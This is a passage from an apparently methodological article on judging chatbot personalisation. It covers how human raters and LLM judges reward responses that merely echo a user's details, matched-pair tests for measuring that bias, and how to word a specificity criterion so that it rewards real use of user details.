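The *Web Appendix to "Personalization in Email Marketing"* (2017) describes another experiment, which is closer to an echoing chatbot response. A company that sold courses sent 99,341 emails to work addresses. Half of the emails had five extra words in the body, including the name of the recipient's employer. The recipients knew where they worked and that the sender could tell from the address. Leads still doubled, from 0.11% to 0.22%, and slightly fewer people unsubscribed. The subject lines were identical and the two groups opened the emails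 at about the same rate, so the effect must have come from the body text.

The effect was tiny in absolute terms, at about one extra lead for every 900 emails. That is worthwhile for a company that sends a hundred thousand emails, but it is very weak evidence of how a typical recipient felt, because more than 99% of both groups did not become leads.

Other email data suggest the opposite. Temple University's *Professor Sunil Wattal measures the business value of personalization* (2012) describes an analysis of more than 10 million adverts that a website sent to over 600,000 customers. Customers responded negatively to personalised greetings, especially if they didn't know the firm well, but positively when the firm used its information to personalise the products. They were apparently happier for the firm to use what it knew than to recite it, which resembles the contrast between tacit use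 and explicit mention.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully. The companies and their customers differed, and a name in a subject line probably stands out less once every advertiser uses one. Together, the results suggest that repeating a detail can attract attention or arouse suspicion, depending on who repeats it and whether the recipient trusts them.

### Being paraphrased

Conversation is a better comparison for chatbots than advertising, because the listener responds to something the person has just said. Advice on listening often recommends paraphrasing the speaker. However, *Supportive Communication and the Adequate Paraphrase* points out that the evidence for paraphrasing comes largely from formal helping settings, such as counselling, and that people readily apply it to everyday support without much testing.

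Weger, Castle and Emmett (2010), in *Active Listening In Peer Interviews*, interviewed 180 students about comprehensive examinations. Interviewers responded to each student's opinions with either a paraphrase or a simple acknowledgement. Students found the interviewers who paraphrased more socially attractive, which roughly means more pleasant company. Surprisingly, the paraphrases did not make students feel better understood, even though the technique is mainly meant to show understanding. They also did not make students more satisfied with the conversation.

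A later experiment, which also tested advice, had a more favourable result. In *The Relative Effectiveness of Active Listening in Initial Interactions* (2014), 115 students each talked to one of ten trained students, who responded with active listening, advice or short acknowledgements such as "I see". Those who received active listening felt more understood than those in the other two groups. But they were no more satisfied than the students who received advice, and found their partners no more attractive. The active listening and advice groups were both somewhat more satisfied than the students who received only acknowledgements, and found their partners somewhat more attractive.

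The active listeners in this experiment both paraphrased and asked questions. A good question can show that the listener has thought about what the speaker said, so the feeling of being understood may not have come from paraphrase alone. The advice was also unsolicited, whereas Priya asked for hers.

That difference seems to matter. The 2014 paper reviews a study of a telephone crisis service in which volunteers who gave advice came across as more helpful and likeable than those who listened empathically. Students in academic counselling also preferred advice early in the relationship, but a third study, again of crisis volunteers, favoured empathic responses. The paper suggests that people who go to a counsellor may want advice more than validation. Most people who ask a chatbot whether to pay off a credit card are in the same position.

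### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the experiments measured different things. Customers were tipping the waitress, and they may have liked her more without thinking that the repetition improved their meal. Sales leads from the emails measured interest in a product. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would rather receive, so they had to weigh charm against a clear plan or a direct recommendation. Weger and colleagues found a similar split within a single experiment, in which students liked the person who paraphrased but didn't feel better understood.

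Longer use of a chatbot shows the same divide between liking and usefulness. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. The model had either summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, a profile based on a survey, or no personal information. Repeated exposure had a larger effect than personalisation on how useful, competent and close the model seemed. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which access to past chats made people more likely to regard an AI as a friend, but no more likely to find it engaging or likeable.

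Echoing may also work better when raters score one response at a time than when they compare two. Each diner experienced one kind of service and each email recipient saw one version of the advert, so they had nothing to compare the repetition with. Van Baaren adds that people do not generally notice when someone is mimicking them. But someone who sees Priya's Responses A and B side by side will almost certainly notice the added sentence. None of these experiments tested whether comparing responses makes echoing less effective.

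The source of the detail probably matters too. The memories in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from earlier conversations and from events the participants had entered separately. Mentioning last weekend's football in an answer about a presentation is intrusive unless it improves the answer. Priya put her savings and her debt in the question itself, so she would be less surprised to see them again. The poor results for aggressive personalisation may therefore overstate how much people mind a response repeating what they have just typed.

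Finally, users and third-party raters have different weaknesses. Priya knows whether she has a sister who could lend her money in an emergency, and whether her night shifts affect her finances. A stranger has to guess, and may instead check whether the response mentions the facts in her message. But a stranger is less likely to feel flattered when a chatbot mentions Priya's children.

The automatic evaluators were third parties too, and they chose the answers with memories far more often than the users did. Human third parties might do the same, but none judged these pairs in the study.

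Users can be wrong about whether anyone has understood them. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap* reports research showing that speakers who feel heard often haven't been, and that feigned attention easily misleads them. A user's statement that a response "really understood my situation" is therefore weak evidence that the response engaged with that situation, though it is good evidence of how the user felt.

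### Choosing and instructing raters

The right rater depends on what the score is for. A team that wants to know whether users will enjoy a response should ask those users. To find out whether the response engages with a user detail, the team needs raters who will apply the deletion and swap tests, preferably after some training. Users can say which details matter and whether the response drew the right conclusions from them, but their general preference can't replace the tests, and would have given the wrong answer in the presentation example.

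If the same person has to provide both judgments, they should answer separate questions. For example:

- Which answer would you rather receive?
- What in this answer would have to change if your situation were different?
- Did the answer assume anything about you that is wrong or that you didn't want it to assume?

Asking about preference first is sensible, because the second question prompts people to look for personalisation they might otherwise ignore. As in the swap test, a reply that names only repeated details doesn't count.

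The instructions should not suggest that a more personal answer is a better one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* handled this fairly well by telling participants to "Judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user." But the previous sentence told them that the responses differed in how they used memory, which may have made them look for those differences. A neutral instruction would say only that there are two answers to the same question.

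In that study, length and layout predicted people's choices better than any memory-related feature, so raters who seem to reward repeated details may be rewarding a longer answer with more headings. In Priya's case, a fairer comparison would give A an extra opening sentence as long as B's but with none of her details, such as a general remark that it is common to have savings and a debt at the same time. If raters still scored B higher for specificity, the repeated details would be the likely cause.

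A team should run this kind of check before trusting its raters. If raters score B above A for specificity, they are rewarding echoing and need better instructions. If they only say they would rather receive B, they may like having their details acknowledged, which is a legitimate preference. The team should also vary the order of the two responses and let raters call them equal.

The same raters should judge some pairs again a few days later. Slight preferences deserve particular caution, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 17 of 29 slight preferences. If a preference for the echoing response disappears on the second reading, it is a poor reason to reward echoing.

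## How to measure what an LLM judge gives for repeated details

A team that relies on an LLM judge should measure how many points the judge gives for repetition alone. Judges seem to differ widely in this. Zhang and colleagues compared five LLM judges with human raters and found that some gave higher ratings to responses that named something about the user, while one gave them clearly lower ratings. But those responses also differed in other ways. Measuring the effect of echoing itself requires scoring the same answer with and without the repeated details.

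### How five judges compared with people

Zhang and colleagues drew their users from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. An LLM read each user's past conversations and inferred attributes, such as being a Java developer. The researchers then paired these attributes with questions from another dataset and had three human annotators and five LLMs judge whether each attribute was relevant.

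Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the LLMs marked 40–60%. The LLMs agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.60) more than the annotators did (0.43), but agreement between LLMs and annotators was only 0.30. Checking one LLM against another would therefore have done little to expose the problem. For a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, the small model Qwen3-4B marked the user being "a creative individual" as relevant because the explanation could mention composing. A judge that marks attributes as relevant this easily may also be too ready to accept a mention as personalisation.

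Next, each of the five LLMs wrote personalised responses using only the attributes that most annotators had marked as relevant. The annotators and the five LLMs compared these with generic responses, in random order. For each attribute, they rated their preference on a five-point scale, where 3 was neutral and higher ratings favoured the personalised response. The annotators gave 1,101 ratings.

They rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones, which includes ties. This is a poor result given that the models didn't have to work out which attributes mattered. The LLM judges were all more generous:

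| Judge | Mean rating | Correlation with the annotators' average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Llama gave the most generous scores and also had the highest correlation with the annotators, so a judge can inflate its scores and still rank responses comparatively well. The correlations are low, but the annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with each other. By a standard formula, a similar fourth annotator would correlate at roughly 0.44 with the average of the other three, which isn't far above Llama's 0.38. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the human ratings reached about 0.3.

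To find out whether explicitly mentioning an attribute affected the ratings, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to identify the responses that did so. For each judge, they then subtracted the mean rating of responses without explicit mentions from the mean rating of those with them. The gap was 0.03 for the annotators, −0.07 for GPT-5.4 and −0.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several open-weight judges had positive gaps.

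Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), the researchers' summary of the study, attributes much of the judges' generosity to mechanical mentions such as "Given your interest in machine learning…". That may be true of some open-weight judges. But Claude and GPT-5.4 also gave higher average ratings than the annotators, even though they rated responses with mentions slightly or much lower than those without, so something else must have raised their averages.

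Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own responses also tended to reward mentions more as judges. Claude mentioned attributes in only 5% of its responses, the lowest rate of the five, and was the only judge with a significant negative gap. The rank correlation between the rate of mentions and the reward for them was 0.90 (p = 0.04). With five models, this means the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. Of the 120 possible orders, five match at least that closely, so a match this good would occur by chance about 4% of the time, or 8% if an equally strong match in the opposite direction also counts. This is suggestive evidence at best, but it is a good reason not to let one model both write and judge the responses without checking.

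### Why the rating gap can mislead

Zhang and colleagues did not insert mentions into responses but compared responses that already had them with responses that didn't, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their ratings. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with reward models. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes only typos will seem to penalize negativity.

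Suppose a judge ignores mentions of user details and gives 4 points to a detailed plan and 3 to a thin one. If 80% of the responses with mentions contain detailed plans, compared with 40% of the others, the two groups average 3.8 and 3.4. The 0.4-point gap comes entirely from the plans, so attributing it to the mentions would be an error.

Claude's gap of −0.39 could have a similar cause. Claude wrote so few mentions that its own responses were probably overrepresented in the group without them. If it preferred its own writing for some unrelated reason, its gap would be negative even if it ignored mentions. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, found that most of the judges it tested favoured responses from their own model or a related one. It estimates this bias by subtracting the preference in human labels from the judge's preference for the related model. It then subtracts the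 same difference for six unrelated judges, because all LLM judges might like a particular model's writing more than people do.

The gap also combines empty echoes of user details with useful mentions. The annotators' gap of 0.03 could mean that mentions didn't affect their judgments, or that they liked the useful mentions and disliked the empty echoes about equally.

The annotators also judged on behalf of strangers, whereas the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, ideally, people would judge the responses personalised for them. The researchers also gave both annotators and LLMs an attribute and asked which response they preferred. A judge scoring a specificity criterion has a different task, and might score the same mention higher or lower.

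### How researchers edit a response and score it again

We can avoid these problems by changing one thing about a response and measuring how its score changes. Reber and colleagues define the effect of a feature as the average difference in score between a response with the feature and the same response without it. The rating gap differs because it compares different responses.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran a version of this test on LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did in 2 (8.7%). These judges are all obsolete, so the figures are only of historical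 interest. The design is still useful, and it can test for echoing if the added text repeats the user's details instead of the answer.

Zheng's team also found that the judges always rated two identical answers as a tie. Judges that passed this easy check could still fail badly when the repetition was a paraphrase.

D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025), in *YESciEval*, designed a mild and a severe edit for each of the nine items in a rubric for answers to scientific questions. For conciseness, the mild edit added a redundant version of the last sentence, and the severe edit added redundant text after every sentence. They decided in advance that a good judge should give at most 3 out of 5 after a mild edit and 1 after a severe one. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest judge, gave average correctness scores above 4 to answers that contained unrelated sports news.

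The right result for a specificity criterion is just as easy to decide in advance. Adding an echo should not change the score, because it doesn't make the response fit the user any better.

An edit can change grades substantially even when the judge is consistent. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to models' answers without changing what they said, then had GPT-4o grade them again. For most of the models, the share marked correct rose by about 7 to 13 percentage points. One model's score on a set of factual questions rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When Su graded one set of unedited answers five times, 95–97% of them received the same grade every time. Repeated grading therefore measures how noisy a judge is, but it does not reveal a bias that appears every time.

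Editing can introduce errors, especially when an LLM does it. An LLM told to make a review more positive may also correct the spelling. Reber and colleagues deal with this by having the LLM rewrite the response and then rewrite the result back. They compare the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling, and ignore the original. The side effects cancel out on average if they are additive and don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Tests for echoing rarely need this, since a person can insert one sentence and leave every other word alone.

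Length is harder to deal with, because an added sentence always makes the response longer. For most of the biases it studies, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) excludes any starting pair in which the rejected response is more than twice as long as the chosen one. That limit would not be enough here. Priya's Response A has 36 words and Response B has 63, so the pair would be within the limit even though B is 75% longer, and a separate control for length is needed.

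### Building the matched pairs

The following test combines these ideas. It takes a day or so of careful writing and very little computing.

1. Collect about 40 questions from different users, or invented ones, who describe their circumstances. The questions should resemble those the rubric will be used for.
2. Write or choose a generic answer to each question that contains no user details. This is the original version.
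3. Make the echo version by adding a sentence that repeats the user's details and does nothing else. Apply the deletion test. If anything besides the original answer survives, rewrite the sentence.
4. Make the filler version by adding a sentence of about the same length in the same place. It should contain no user details and no advice.
5. Score all three versions with the judge, rubric and settings in actual use, giving the judge the user's message each time.
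6. For each question, subtract the score of the original from the score of the echo version, and do the same for the filler version. Then subtract the filler version's score from the echo version's.

For Priya, A is the original and B is the echo version. The filler version could begin, "Many people find themselves with some money put aside and money owing at the same time, and it can be hard to know what to do first." That sentence has 27 words, the same number as B's opening.

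The echoing sentences should vary. If all 40 begin with the user's name, the test will measure how much the judge rewards names. Some could list facts, others paraphrase the user's worry, and others use the "Given your interest in…" formula. The details should also range from central ones, like Priya's interest rate, to marginal ones, like her city.

If a judge scores one response per call and has no memory of earlier calls, the order of the versions cannot affect its scores. Randomising the order is still sensible, in case the model or service changes partway through. Order matters a great deal when a judge compares two responses. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, even GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time. They recommend either assigning positions at random or running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer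 wins twice. *PRIMEAPE* averages the two orders instead, which keeps more information.

If the judge's scores for the same response vary between runs, each version should be scored several times and the scores averaged. The sample is still 40 pairs, and counting five runs as 200 pairs would make the result look far more certain than it is.

### A worked example

Suppose a team runs this test with 40 questions and a judge that scores specificity from 1 to 5. Adding the echo raises the score by two points in 9 cases and by one point in 12. It makes no difference in 13 cases and lowers the score by one point in 6. The total gain is 18 + 12 − 6 = 24 points, so the mean difference is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6 points. The standard deviation of the differences is about 1.0.

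The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs, or 1.0 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.16. For 40 pairs, a 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus about 2.02 standard errors, which gives 0.6 ± 0.32, or about 0.3 to 0.9. This judge almost certainly scores the echo versions higher.

The filler raises the score by an average of 0.2. Subtracting this leaves 0.4 as the effect of the repeated details themselves. The interval for that figure has to come from the 40 differences between the echo and filler versions, not from subtracting one interval from another. If all three sets of differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the results are:

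| Comparison | Mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Echo minus original | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Filler minus original | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| Echo minus filler | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

The filler effect could easily be zero, so the team can't say with any confidence that the judge rewards length. The team can be fairly confident that the judge rewards repeated details, though the effect could be anything from trivial to serious. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many pairs, or 160.

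An average difference of 0.4 could easily decide which chatbot the team chooses, because it would apply to every response that echoes the user's details. If one chatbot always began by summarising the user's situation and another never did, the first would average about 0.4 higher for specificity, even if their advice were identical.

The team should also read the cases, particularly the 9 that gained two points and the 6 that lost one. The large gains might all come from messages with many numbers, which would suggest a more specific fault in the judge. The losses might come from echoes of sensitive details, such as a diagnosis.

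For a yes/no criterion, the team can count the verdicts that change. If adding the echo turns 14 fails into passes and 2 passes into fails, the pass rate rises by 12 in 40, or 30 percentage points. The same calculation gives an interval of roughly 12 to 48 points. The team again needs to subtract the effect of the filler before attributing the rise to the repeated details.

### What the results mean

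In the worked example, the echo scores higher than the filler, so the judge is giving credit for user details that don't improve the response. The usual remedy is to reword the criterion and run the test again on new questions, because reusing the same 40 could lead to wording that works only for them.

If the echo and the filler had both gained 0.6, the judge would be rewarding length, or perhaps a friendly opening. Telling it to ignore repeated user details would probably not help much. The same fault would raise the score of any response that started with a general remark.

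Finding no difference is the hoped-for result, but it needs two checks. The first is whether the confidence interval is narrow enough. With 40 pairs and a standard deviation of 1.0, a mean difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.3, so the judge could still be giving a fifth of a point for echoing. The team should decide before the test how large an effect it will ignore. The second is whether the judge can recognise engagement at all, since a judge that gave every response a 3 would also show no difference.

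For that second check, the team can write engaged answers to the same questions and score them too. Priya's four responses show which comparisons to make:

| Comparison | What differs | What a good judge of specificity should do |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B adds an echo | Give them the same score |
| A and D | D reaches conclusions from Priya's details without naming them | Score D clearly higher |
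| D and C | C also names the figures it uses | Give them about the same score |

Comparing A and D also shows how large the echo effect is relative to the effect of engagement. If the judge gives 1.2 points for engagement and 0.4 for echoing, a response can get a third of the credit for engagement by repeating what the user said. If the judge gives only 0.3 points for engagement, echoing scores higher, and the criterion does more harm than good.

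Echoing a user's details doesn't make a response less specific, so it should not lower the specificity score. If it does, the judge may be penalizing every mention of the user. This negative echo effect is easy to mistake for good judgement because echoing wastes the reader's time, and a criterion for conciseness might reasonably deduct a point for it.

Comparing C with D tests whether a judge penalizes useful mentions, because the extra figures in C let Priya check the sums. If a judge scores C half a point lower than D, it has this fault, and a team that chose responses by its scores would end up with advice that leaves out the calculations. Claude's gap of −0.39 in the study by Zhang and colleagues might reflect this fault, a justified penalty for empty mentions, or neither. A matched-pair test with both kinds of mention could distinguish these explanations.

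Trying to make a judge stricter can easily cause this fault. When D'Souza and colleagues trained their small judge only on examples of flawed answers, it became too harsh. It properly distinguished good answers from flawed ones only after they trained it on both. A team that tells its judge to be suspicious of repeated details should therefore rerun the comparison between C and D as well as the one between A and B.

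### Comparing the judge with people

Human raters can score the same responses, ideally after practising the deletion and swap tests. If they score the echo and filler versions the same and the judge does not, the fault is probably in the judge or its prompt. If they also score the echo 0.4 higher, the wording of the criterion is a more likely cause, because the raters and the judge applied it the same way.

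Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this kind of comparison for five features of responses, including length, jargon and sycophancy. They used the double-rewriting method to make pairs of responses and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. LLM judges preferred the more sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. Echoing was not one of the five features, so the same method would have to be applied to it separately.

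Bharadwaj's team used two measures because either can mislead on its own. Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the edited version. Miscalibration is the share in which the judge disagrees with the majority of the human raters. If a judge prefers the edited version in 80% of pairs and people prefer it in 50%, they could disagree on anywhere from 30% to 70% of the pairs, depending on how much their choices overlap. They can disagree often even when their skews are equal. The reward models in the study, for example, preferred sycophantic responses about as often as people did, but often not in the same pairs.

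A judge and a group of raters might both prefer the echo version half the time, with the judge choosing it when it lists the most details and the raters choosing it when it confirms an ambiguous figure. Comparing only their average preferences would make the judge look perfectly calibrated. The team could find the problem by looking at the pairs where the judge and raters disagree, which would also show what its criterion fails to explain.

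The test needs repeating whenever the judge model, its prompt or the wording of the criterion changes. A change of judge model is particularly easy to miss, because a provider may replace the model behind a service while the team's rubric stays the same. If the team keeps all three versions of each answer, repeating the test on 40 questions requires only 120 new scores.

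## How to word a specificity criterion

If a matched-pair test shows that a judge gives points for repeated details, the criterion's wording is the easiest thing to change. Some criteria reward echoing even when the judge applies them perfectly, so it makes sense to check what the wording requires before looking for a fault in the judge model.

### Four drafts of one criterion

Each of these drafts could serve as a yes/no specificity criterion:

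1. The response refers to the user's details.
2. The response is tailored to the user.
3. At least one recommendation or inference in the response depends on a detail the user gave, and would have to change if that detail changed.
4. Applies only if some detail the user gave should affect a good answer. Otherwise, mark "not applicable". Pass if at least one recommendation or inference depends on such a detail and would have to change if the detail changed. Naming, listing or paraphrasing details earns no credit by itself. Using a detail without naming it earns the same credit as using and naming it.

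The table shows how Priya's four responses would do if the scorer followed each draft exactly.

| Draft | A: generic | B: echoing | C: engaged, with mentions | D: engaged, by tacit use | Where B ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Level with C, above D |
| 2 | Fail | Probably pass | Pass | Uncertain | Perhaps level with C and above D |
| 3 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Below both |
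| 4 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Below both |

Draft 1 checks only for mentions, so it puts B above D, and also above C if the scorer counts the mentions. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) found similar criteria when it used LLMs to extract reusable criteria from pairs of responses that people had compared. One criterion, from the public collection HH-RLHF, requires a response to "explicitly recognize the user's stated information or expressed experience" before giving any other content. B meets it and C doesn't. Another from the same collection requires the answer in the first sentence with no preamble, which C meets and B doesn't. The method favoured criteria that often distinguished the two responses, whichever one people had chosen, so neither criterion is good evidence of what people like.

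Draft 2 describes the right quality but leaves each scorer to decide what counts as evidence of it, so a hurried scorer may pass B because it mentions the user's details and overlook that D uses them without mentioning them.

Draft 3 puts the swap test in one sentence, so B fails and C and D pass, as they did under that test.

Draft 4 gives the same four verdicts, so we can't tell from Priya's responses whether its extra sentences help. Those sentences are meant for judges that would otherwise go back to counting mentions, and for questions unlike Priya's. The words "such a detail" also fix a small flaw in draft 3, which could give a chatbot credit for changing its financial advice when Priya's name changed to Peter.

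### One criterion for every question, or one for each

A team can reuse draft 4 for any question, or it can write a new criterion for each question that names what the detail should lead to. For Priya, this might be "The response works out what would be left for emergencies after paying off the card." B fails this criterion, C and D pass, and the judge doesn't have to imagine a different user.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had annotators write rubrics this way, with 2 to 10 yes/no items for each request. The annotators saw only the request, not any responses, and included requirements the user had implied. For example, a request for a walking tour for the elderly implies rest breaks and accessible routes, which a response can't provide just by repeating the word "elderly".

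The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses. The researchers favoured pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning was flawed. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini chose the better response only 40.2% of the time, which is worse than chance. Judges that wrote their own rubrics first reached about 58%. The researchers report a 27% gap in accuracy between model-written and human-written rubrics, so having an LLM write the criteria would lose much of the benefit.

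Question-specific criteria take more work, and the author has to foresee every good way of using a detail. A response might engage with Priya's situation by telling her to keep £3,000 back because she has two children and pay off the rest over a few months, but a criterion that mentions only full repayment could fail it. They suit a fixed test set that a team will use many times. For live conversations, where nobody knows the questions in advance, draft 4 is more practical.

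### Separate items for grounding and substance

Scientific peer review has a problem similar to echoing. A reviewer who writes "Section 4 compares three models on two datasets" identifies a part of the paper precisely but gives its authors nothing to act on. Researchers who score review comments have dealt with this in different ways.

*ProReviewer* (2026), a system that generates reviews, separately scores grounding (where the issue arises), actionability (what to improve), technical depth and verifiability from 1 to 5. *RbtAct* (2026) also scores groundedness and specificity separately. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) has a single scale, "grounding specificity", for how explicitly a comment refers to part of the paper and how clearly it identifies the issue there. According to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), RevUtil, a set of 1,430 human-annotated review points, also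 combines grounding and specificity.

Even the combined scales require a comment to do more than refer to part of the paper. Under the criteria in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), a specific comment must detail what is wrong or missing in that part. The guidelines in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) also cover comments that make clear which section they concern without naming it, which is close to tacit use.

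Separate items for naming details and using them help a team diagnose echoing, because a chatbot that echoes will score high on the first and low on the second. But the items work less well for advice than for peer review. Authors need to know which part of a long paper a comment is about, so the reference helps them even when the rest of the comment is poor. Mentioning where Priya lives doesn't help her in the same way, because she already knows it. If a rubric gave one point for naming her details and one for using them, B and D would both score 1.

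A better grounding item for advice would test whether everything the response states about the user is true. *ActReview* (2026) similarly instructs its judge to penalise suggestions that invent content for the paper. B would score no higher than A on such an item, since neither invents anything. A team that still wants to know how often responses mention user details can record that without scoring it.

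Separate items also help only if the judge can distinguish between them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (*When Judgment Becomes Noise*, 2025) had four LLM judges score responses for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In one setting, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. Some of that correlation could be real, because good answers tend to be good in several ways, but completeness and conciseness should conflict fairly often. Scoring one criterion at a time changed the scores a lot but not the ranking of the models, so separate calls to the judge may not solve the problem.

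### Deducting points or withholding them

Draft 4 gives no credit for an echo. A rubric could also deduct points for one, with an item such as "The response repeats the user's details without using them (−2)." B would then score below A, which is defensible in a score for overall quality but wrong in a score for specificity, where they should score the same.

A penalty for echoing also gives the judge another way to make a mistake. Suppose engagement earns 5 points and echoing loses 2. A judge that mistakes the three figures in C for echoes would give C 3 points and D 5. Some judges may already be too hard on mentions. If the rubric only withholds credit for echoing, C keeps its 5 points as long as the judge notices the £1,800.

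*ActReview* avoids this problem by having its judge penalize suggestions that tell authors to "add more details" or "clarify the method" without explaining how. Because the penalty is for missing substance, it doesn't affect a comment that names a section and then gives proper guidance. The equivalent for Priya would be a penalty for advice that leaves her main question unanswered, which would apply equally to A and B.

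Penalising echoes makes the most sense when another item in the rubric rewards them. If the judge gives response B a point for warmth because it opens with the user's name and circumstances, B keeps that point even if it gets none for specificity. Rewording the warmth item would still be more direct.

### Adding scores or making substance a precondition

In a rubric that adds up its items, a response can make up for a lack of substance elsewhere. Suppose a rubric has four items with equal weight, and a response's score is the fraction that it passes:

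| Item | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The response is clear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It names details the user gave | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A recommendation or inference depends on a detail | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score by adding** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| **Score capped at 0.50 if the last item fails** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If the points are simply added, B ties with D. Making substance a precondition breaks the tie by limiting how much B can score without substance. Roy and colleagues call this a non-compensation rule. In their example, a response can't score more than 2 overall unless it scores at least 3 for correctness.

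The cap has two drawbacks. First, it makes the score depend much more on a single verdict. If the judge wrongly fails C on the last item, C loses 0.25 under addition and 0.50 under the cap. Second, the cap can give the same score to responses of different quality. An echoing response that was sound but unclear would score 0.50, the same as B, even though B is better.

The team could avoid the second drawback with a narrower condition, counting the item for naming details only if the item for using them passes. B would still score 0.50, but the unclear response would score 0.25. Leaving out the naming item is simpler and has the same effect on B, so the condition is worth adding only if the team wants responses to show which details they used. The choice matters more once a model is trained on the scores.

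### Asking the judge to quote

The criterion can also require the judge to give evidence before its verdict, by copying the words that depend on a user's detail, naming the detail and saying what would change if the detail did. For C, the judge could copy "leaves £1,800 for emergencies", name the savings and say that the figure would fall if the savings were smaller. In B, it would find only the user's own details and advice that suits anyone. Sharma and colleagues similarly had annotators highlight the words behind their empathy ratings. The team can also read the evidence when a verdict looks wrong.

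However, a response can engage with a user's details without containing a sentence that the judge can quote. A good recipe for someone with a nut allergy may engage with the allergy by containing no nuts. The chatbot that put Tom's three dates side by side engaged with them by selecting them. The instruction should therefore let the judge describe something the response left out or arranged, though a judge could then wrongly credit an omission that had nothing to do with the user.

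A quotation doesn't prove that the judge reached its verdict by reading the quoted words. *RubricBench* warns that judges without explicit constraints often make up critiques to justify a biased judgment. Among the peer-review rubrics, *RbtAct* has its judge give detailed reasoning for every score, while *ActReview* tells its judge to return whole numbers and no reasoning. A team can run its matched pairs with and without the quotation to see whether requiring it reduces the points for echoing enough to justify the longer output.

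### When the criterion should not apply

If Priya asks how many grams are in an ounce, the best answer uses none of her details. That answer would fail drafts 1 to 3, but a chatbot could pass draft 1 by adding that the conversion might be useful for a nurse in Leeds.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PRISK that includes questions of this kind. The researchers took some from existing benchmarks of common sense, school mathematics and general knowledge, and reworded them to sound like a user's message. Others are factual questions in ten areas of life, such as careers and finance, which the researchers filtered to remove any that needed personal context to answer. PRISK's 3,000 manually verified cases also cover two other risks of personalisation.

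Each case comes with a profile of ten attributes, including age, profession and health, and a set of past conversations. The conversations are on subjects close to the question but contain nothing that would help to answer it, so they work as bait. A model answers under four conditions:

- with no information about the user
- with the profile
- with relevant-looking passages from the past conversations (three, in the main results)
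- with both the profile and the passages

An LLM judge then scores the answers to the factual questions from 1 (many irrelevant personal references) to 5 (none). The researchers rescale this linearly to a percentage, so 1 becomes 0%, 3 becomes 50% and 5 becomes 100%. For the benchmark questions, they also check whether the final answer is correct. Across 13 models, personal context worsened irrelevant personalisation by an average of 45.9%.

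That figure is less surprising than it looks, since a model that knows nothing about the user has no details to include. It still shows that models often use personal information just because they have it. The judge's scale covers only what the response says about the user, so a response could get a 5 even if the profile skewed its answer without being mentioned. The separate check for correctness is useful for this reason.

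Another part of PRISK shows that depending on a user detail isn't always good. Wang and colleagues combined 50 invented users with 100 open-ended requests for advice and collected all the options models suggested for each request, about 20 on average. They measured how many of the options useful to each user appeared in that user's answer. They also compared how often models left out a useful option for users with and without a given attribute, such as being female. If a chatbot stops suggesting a good career because the user is a woman, its advice depends on a user detail and would pass draft 3. Under draft 4, it would get no credit for this, because her sex shouldn't affect a good answer.

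*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of cases in which an assistant should hold back. It has 200 users, built from more than a million anonymised social media interactions, and tests whether an assistant personalises when it should and not otherwise. It distinguishes four forms of over-personalisation: fatigue (bringing up an interest too often), inappropriateness, irrelevance and sycophancy. One of its examples is referring to a preference too explicitly, as in "I know you like X".

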